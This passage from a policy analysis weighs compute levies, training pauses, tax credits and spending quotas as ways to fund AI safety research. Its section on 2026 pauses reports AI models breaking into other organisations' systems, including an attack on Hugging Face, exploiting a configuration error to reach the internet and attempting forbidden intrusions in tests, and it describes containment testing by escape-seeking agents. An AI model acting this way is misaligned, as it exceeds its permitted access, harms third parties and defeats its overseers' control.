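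The AI Futures Project takes the more direct approach of setting minimum shares of compute. In its example, which Gan describes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, at least 70% of compute must serve customers and at least 25% must go to safety research that the developer publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. A developer that had used 5% of its compute for safety research would have to raise that share to at least 25%, so its safety research would lose compute only if its total compute fell by more than 80%.

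In Gan's equations, these shares extend the takeoff period from 18 to about 33 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 12%. The 15-month delay exceeds Gan's 12-month limit, which is based on the Project's estimate of how soon a rival could catch up with a leader that stopped. Less demanding shares would shorten the delay but also reduce the benefit. The publication requirement helps outsiders check what the developer counts as safety research, though some results, such as new ways to defeat a safeguard, may be too dangerous to publish.

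A complete pause can help or hurt safety, depending on how the compute is used. The Project also lists a pause in which all compute serves customers. Safety research then has no dedicated compute, and safety learning in Gan's model runs at half its normal speed. If the compute from capability research goes to safety instead, safety learning runs at more than twice its normal speed.

A cap on compute could leave capability researchers with too little to do, or it could make the developer need them more to make up for the missing compute. In the earlier worked example, the laboratory spends 70% of its research budget on compute and has a cost response (η) of 1.5. Halving its compute would reduce the value it places on an additional capability researcher by nearly 80% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, but raise it by about 13% if σ is 2.5. Unless the law also limits how many people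 work on capability, a cap makes researchers available for safety work only if they are poor substitutes for compute.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 after their models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. This included reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | What stopped | For how long | Where staff and compute went |
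|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks for the first; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Securing research systems, monitoring, alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Mainly security |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Testing and repairing containment |

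OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload separately. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, when some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

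The pause interrupted safety research as well as capability research. OpenAI had to move many projects to more secure systems before they could resume. It moved safety and alignment projects first, but they did not necessarily get more compute than they had before the attack.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's account supports this only if safety includes security and monitoring. The company described substantial engineering work to isolate its systems. It also announced more alignment training and evaluation, but did not say how much compute or how many people these would receive. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company was putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act, but does not give an amount either.

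The only figure OpenAI published is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Monitoring is required for all RL training and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. It raises the cost of that inference about as much as a 20% tax would, but the money pays for protection instead of going to the government. Whether this spending counts as funding for safety research depends on the definition, as with Anthropic's screening of its agents.

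At Anthropic, the incidents included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. According to Nolan (2026), the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This suggests that a company that suddenly needs more security work may take staff from other parts of the business. Since these were product engineers, the move doesn't show that a pause turns capability researchers into safety researchers.

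In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training again. This pause, too, mainly benefited security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

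OpenAI's posts on its summer pause contain no revenue figures. A company can keep selling its existing models while training is stopped, so most of any lost revenue would come later, from delayed releases. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model. But its sales also depend on demand, prices and rivals' products, and two weeks of revenue data would show little about the delay's effect.

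These pauses can't show what a lasting rule would do to research funding. They were too short to change chip orders or hiring plans, and the companies expected to resume. Both companies were changing their security at the same time, and neither published how it divided its compute before and after the pause. Anthropic's finding that safety received 6% of research compute comes from a week in July, before its pause. The same measurement in August would have been among the most useful evidence on this question.

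The companies also acted separately. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted it didn't need to slow down days before OpenAI announced its first pause. A developer that stops alone has a strong reason to restart quickly, which an industry-wide rule would weaken. The September pause may still have affected planning. OpenAI expects more pauses to be necessary, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. If pauses become regular, developers may start to budget for them.

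### Whether safety research stalls in a pause

Some opponents of an early pause argue that safety research needs the newest models. felipecalerof calls the range of capability just below the dangerous level a "critical window". In this window, researchers can reproduce the failures they worry about, and the models are good enough to help with the research. A pause before the window stops development at a point when each month of safety work achieves less, and prevents researchers from finding out where the window begins.

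Faster progress after the pause makes this problem worse. While training is on hold, companies install more chips and improve their algorithms, and they can use both when the pause ends. Suppose the laboratory in Gan's model pauses for a year at the start, while its compute quadruples, and then returns half of its compute to capability research. Development then takes 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays completion by only about five months. The second half of the capability scale, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

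The extra chips can help safety instead if the limit on speed continues after the pause. Gan points out that the laboratory could then follow its original timetable with an eighth of its compute, because an eighth of the larger stock equals half of the old one. More than a third of its compute would be available for safety research or customers. All of this assumes that the laboratory keeps buying chips at the same rate while it can't use them to train better models.

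Supporters of a pause reply that researchers don't yet understand the models they already have. The incidents of 2026 support this. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could behave, and it has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. OpenAI based a similar test on the Hugging Face attack. Its GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Both companies got these findings from models they had already trained.

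The incidents also support part of the objection. Researchers could study this behaviour only because the models were capable of breaking into real systems, and a pause a few years earlier would probably have left them without good examples. Dario Amodei uses a similar point to argue for slowing down now. According to Gan, he believes that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones, and that slower development could give them an extra year or two. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether current models are advanced enough for safety research.

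The length of the pause matters too. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability, so a paused laboratory never runs out of useful work. felipecalerof expects diminishing returns and would let capability rise slowly so that researchers get new models to study. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns fall. Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to learn from current models in a few weeks, but they might over several years.

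In Gan's model, safety research should get more compute relative to customers early in the takeoff period than late in it. This can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive by the end. Such a gain would be hard to achieve in 18 months, although AI systems that do much of the research themselves might manage it.

An international pause adds a reason to continue safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a country that cheats can pull ahead sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months, or 25 if each country does safety research that the other can verify, because the research makes the agreement more valuable to both.

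A pause also affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Theory and much interpretability research can continue on existing models, but some alignment research happens during training. OpenAI now applies its alignment methods at more stages of its RL runs, and it needed smaller runs to test them before restarting the largest one. A ban on all such training would stop this research along with the capability work. To avoid this, a regulator would have to permit limited training for safety experiments and check that developers didn't use it to build better models.

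## Spending the proceeds of a levy on safety research

A compute levy makes research more expensive, but it also raises money that a government could spend on safety research. Safety funding can therefore grow even while research budgets shrink. The overall effect on safety research depends on how much of the revenue goes to it, and on whether public money funds research as useful as the work laboratories cut.

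### How much a country should pay for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value governments put on a life, which is about $10 million when US agencies judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

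In Jones's model, society spends a share x of its income for several years and then faces a single risk of extinction:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1−φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1% after ten years, and spending can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

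Optimal spending in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65.1% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These results appear to depend on a mismatch in the model, which counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. With all ten years of cost included, even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero.

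Jones's main conclusion can still hold after this correction if the risk is higher than he assumes. In the corrected model, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the optimal amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though they weren't limited to the next decade. Some spending is also worthwhile at a 1% risk if the model gives weight to one future generation, as Jones does in a variant.

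The assumption about how much spending reduces risk is also not based on data. Under the baseline formula, spending 1% of US GDP, or about $290 billion, lowers a 1% risk by less than 0.004 percentage points. The first few billion dollars of safety research might achieve much more than that, or much less. Jones listed the effectiveness of such spending as an open question in slides for a July 2025 conference.

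He ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that AI developers use, and spend the revenue on safety research. He can't answer this with his model, because it has no companies, chips or taxes, and the danger in it doesn't depend on how much compute developers use. The model supports safety spending funded from any source, including ordinary taxes. In the slides, he raises the GPU tax as a way to make laboratories take account of the danger they impose on others. That would be a reason to tax compute however the government spent the money.

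A levy could not pay for spending on the scale Jones considers, because raising 1% of US GDP at a 10% rate would require taxing $2.9 trillion of compute a year. Replacing the safety research that the levy itself displaces would cost far less.

### The share of revenue that replaces lost research

The laboratory in the earlier worked example has a research budget of $100 million, a compute share (s) of 70%, a cost response (η) of 1.5 and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. A 10% levy (τ) reduces its net research resources by 10.5%. If safety research receives 6% of the budget and shrinks in proportion, it loses $0.63 million. The laboratory buys compute worth $62 million before the levy, so the government collects $6.2 million. Spending about a tenth of this revenue on safety research replaces the lost money.

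The result doesn't depend much on the size of the levy. Let f be safety's share of research. For a small levy:

- safety research loses f × sητ of the original budget
- the levy raises about sτ of the original budget
- the share of revenue needed is therefore about f × η

With f at 6% and η at 1.5, the share needed is 9%. The worked example gives slightly more because the laboratory buys less compute after the levy. Even if the levy doubles the price of compute, the share needed is only 10–12%, depending on σ. If η is 0, as for the large research-intensive firms in the tax-credit studies, the levy displaces no research, so any money for safety is a gain.

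How the laboratory sets its safety budget matters more. Except in the first row, the next table uses the earlier results for a safety programme that spends 40% of its money on compute.

| What happens to the safety budget | Safety research lost | Share of levy revenue needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in proportion to all research | $0.63m | 10% |
| Stays at 6% of research spending | $0.45m | 7% |
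| Stays at $6 million | $0.24m | 4% |
| Gets what capability research leaves over | $3.6m | 58% |

A tenth of the revenue from a levy on one developer could supply about as much money in six months as Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for AI research in a year. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If it had responded to a 10% levy as the example laboratory does, the levy would have raised about $525 million, and a tenth of that is about $53 million. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research for the whole 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

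### Whether public money buys the same research

A laboratory's own safety team can study a model during training and change how it is trained. An outside group usually gets only the finished model, often through the same interface as paying customers. Public money is therefore a good substitute for a laboratory's own spending on theoretical work and on interpretability research on open models, but a poor one for its spending on alignment work during training unless developers also grant access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with developers, which is different from helping to train them. A government could instead pay developers to do the research, but they would again have an incentive to relabel capability work as safety work.

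The supply of researchers is also a constraint. If a quarter to a third of new research money goes into higher pay, as Goolsbee's estimates imply, the government needs 13–15% of the revenue, instead of 10%, to replace the lost research. This may be too pessimistic for the example laboratory, because it employs about 8% fewer researchers after the levy, and some of those who leave could take publicly funded jobs if they accept public pay.

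Developers may also cut their own safety spending when the government funds safety research. A company that expects outside researchers to publish a useful method has less reason to develop one itself. If developers cut 50 cents for every public dollar, the government must spend twice as much to achieve the same increase in total safety spending. Together with the effect on pay, this raises the required share of revenue to 26–30%.

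Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether public research funding replaces private spending. The economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed studies of the question in 2000 and found that about a third reported that it did. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, where public funding could also increase private spending. For example, a public test that finds a dangerous flaw may force a developer to spend more on fixing it.

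Faivre and Cen point out that a legislature can spend the revenue on something unrelated unless the law earmarks it for safety research. Legislatures can divert even earmarked money. American states collect fees on phone bills to pay for emergency calls, and the Federal Communications Commission reports to Congress every year on states that spend the money elsewhere. A legislature can also offset an earmark by cutting the recipient's regular funding. If the levy brought NIST $55 million and Congress then withdrew its usual $55 million, NIST would gain nothing.

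A fee that goes straight to a regulator is harder to divert. Tobacco companies pay such fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which uses them to regulate tobacco. Faivre and Cen suggest that an AI tax could similarly fund testing, audits and incident reporting. These activities overlap only partly with safety research, so a law that funded "oversight" could leave alignment and interpretability research without funding.

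### What the tax proposals are for

Most proposals to tax AI aim to replace lost tax revenue or share the gains from AI. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how governments could raise money if AI takes over most paid work. It explicitly leaves out taxes as a way to steer technology or to account for existential risk.

Korinek and Lockwood's central distinction is between taxing compute and taxing its final use. A tax on compute is a tax on capital, because companies use chips to produce other things, while a tax on the tokens that households buy is a tax on consumption. As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption and would exempt business customers. They see a larger role for compute taxes only later, if autonomous AI systems come to control much of the economy and use its output for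 their own ends. Even then, they advise exempting AI development.

Under this advice, a token tax would affect developers only by reducing their sales to households, so it would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to businesses. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing economic rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to justify its investment. A tax on the monopoly profits of chip makers could fund safety research without discouraging production, but these profits are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for risk.

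*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for a token tax, defined as a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, such as 10% of the customer's bill. Countries that host few data centres would also collect revenue, because the tax applies where customers use the model. To stop companies from underreporting, cloud providers would check the number of tokens from outside. If that failed, they would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's operation directly.

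The same proposal compares a token tax with a tax on computing operations, which could also cover training. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for the token tax and high for the tax on operations. A government that wants to slow frontier research therefore has a reason to choose the tax on operations. The goals Irwin and colleagues give for a token tax are to protect public revenue, living standards, citizens' political influence and poorer countries, and don't include funding safety research.

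American politicians have proposed several other taxes. According to Faivre and Cen:

- Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in shares of large AI companies, to start a public wealth fund.
- Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental projects.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, with attention to the energy that data centres use.

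Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres to help affected workers and communities. None of these plans, as described, would spend its revenue mainly on safety research. Faivre and Cen note that a tax has a political advantage over other AI rules because the US Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

No country is known to have enacted a levy on training compute as of early December 2026. The closest measure is a tax on data centres' electricity use, which Virginia's legislature approved in June. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), the rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. The state refunds any revenue above $600 million a year, which suggests the tax is meant to balance the budget rather than discourage data centres.

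Virginia's tax is also too small to change research much. An AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the tax adds about 1.5 cents an hour. That is between 0.5% and 1% of the chip's rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

A federal law of December 2026 requires new data centres to pay the full cost of their electricity supply. Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026) reports that states may charge the centres more than this cost and pass the surplus to other electricity customers. The law therefore allows something close to a levy, but the money would lower household bills rather than fund safety research.

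### Objections to a compute tax

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) draws on standard results about efficient taxation to argue that a government seeking revenue should tax what consumers buy, not the inputs to production. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and many other activities, so a tax on it raises costs throughout the economy. Albrecht cites Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". He also argues that legislators would struggle to separate AI compute from other computing, that every exemption would attract lobbyists, and that data centres could move abroad.

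He also argues that the tax would raise too little money to fund large payments to displaced workers. This objection is much weaker for safety research, because spending on it is tiny by comparison.

The efficiency argument is more serious. It implies that a government should pay for safety research from general taxes, unless it has a separate reason to make compute more expensive. Danger to other people would be such a reason, and Korinek and Lockwood endorse the standard result that governments should tax harmful side effects. Albrecht accepts the principle but thinks compute may have large side benefits, because one company's progress helps others. He is also sceptical of arguments from side effects in general, since people can invoke them for almost anything. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how dangerous frontier AI is, which economic theory can't settle.

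In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, Gordon and Patel raise a different problem. A tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. The table shows where slowing AI and raising money start to conflict for the example laboratory. It uses the full model instead of the small-levy formulas, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures.

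| Levy | Research done | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10% | $6.3m |
| 100% | −54% | $30.5m |
| 300% | −81% | $37.4m |
| 900% | −94% | $31.9m |

Up to a levy of about 100%, a higher rate brings more restraint and much more revenue. Above that, revenue hardly grows and eventually falls. These results assume that η stays at 1.5 even at extreme prices, which no study has tested. They suggest that the conflict between restraint and revenue would matter little for a modest safety fund, but a fund that depended on the levy would still lose income if developers moved abroad or learned to train with less compute. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively, because they consider the national debt a more certain danger than mass unemployment.

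In a reply to Albrecht, the blog Bayesian Investor defends a temporary compute tax as insurance. If AI suddenly replaced many workers, tax revenue could collapse just as welfare costs rose, and a government that could raise little more from other taxes might face a debt crisis. The blog concedes that the tax would be inefficient and could drive compute abroad, but argues that data centres take years to move. This defence concerns public finances, and in such a crisis safety research would have to compete with welfare payments for the revenue.

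### Tax credits for safety research

A government can also raise safety spending without taxing compute. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a rule that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so American companies would not fall behind Chinese rivals. They say laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on capability than on safety. Anthropic's figures for one week in July give a ratio of about 16 to 1, but they cover only that company's compute.

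Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* suggests a credit of 25%. Companies would have to publish their findings, subject to security limits, and maintain a public policy on how they manage risk. The credit would expire after ten years. The advocacy group began pressing Republicans to include it in a budget bill in March 2025, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

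To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety than in the previous year, so that the credit doesn't pay for research it already does. But if the credit covers only the increase, it gives companies little reason to spend more, because extra spending this year raises next year's baseline. A company whose safety budget grows every year would gain 25 cents of credit from an additional dollar now and lose 25 cents a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, the net incentive is about 2 cents per dollar. The American research credit had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its baseline was an average of each company's recent spending.

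A company that is losing money, as Anthropic still was in the first half of 2026, also gains little from a credit unless the government pays the credit in cash or lets the company use it in later years. And if research costs affect large developers' decisions as little as the 19-country study suggests, a credit would mostly pay them for work they would have done anyway.

The credit also has to go to safety research itself, not to developers with a good reputation, because Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a somewhat more careful developer can backfire. Another option is to reward the finished product, and AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* suggests that governments do this by favouring verifiably safe systems in their own purchases.

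### Spending quotas

A quota requires developers to spend a minimum share of their research money on safety. Bengio and colleagues called for one-third, to cover ethical use as well as safety. Unlike the minimum compute shares discussed earlier, this share applies to budgets, so it includes spending on staff.

A one-third quota works like a charge on capability research that a developer pays to its own safety team. Under the quota, each dollar of capability research requires 50 cents of safety research, up from about 6 cents, which makes capability research about 41% more expensive. The next table compares the quota with the other policies for the example laboratory. It assumes a cost response of 1.5 throughout, a credit that applies to all safety spending with no baseline, and public research that is as good as private research.

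| Policy | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6m | $94m |
| 10% levy, no revenue for safety | $5.4m | $84m |
| 10% levy, a tenth of revenue for safety | $6m | $84m |
| 10% levy, all revenue for safety | $11.6m | $84m |
| 25% credit | $9.2m | $94m |
| One-third quota | $28m | $56m |

The quota has by far the largest effect on both kinds of research, and it doesn't rely on a legislature to pass the money on. If η is 0, the quota raises safety research funding to $47 million and leaves capability research funding at $94 million, while the credit has no effect.

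These sums overstate how much useful research would increase. A laboratory can't find five times as many good safety researchers in a year, and the quota gives it a strong reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Under a one-third quota, the laboratory could satisfy the law by relabeling $27 million of its original capability budget as safety spending, without changing any research.

An unenforced quota is weaker still. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that less than a year after OpenAI pledged compute for aligning superintelligent AI, the company had disbanded the team responsible and both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed.
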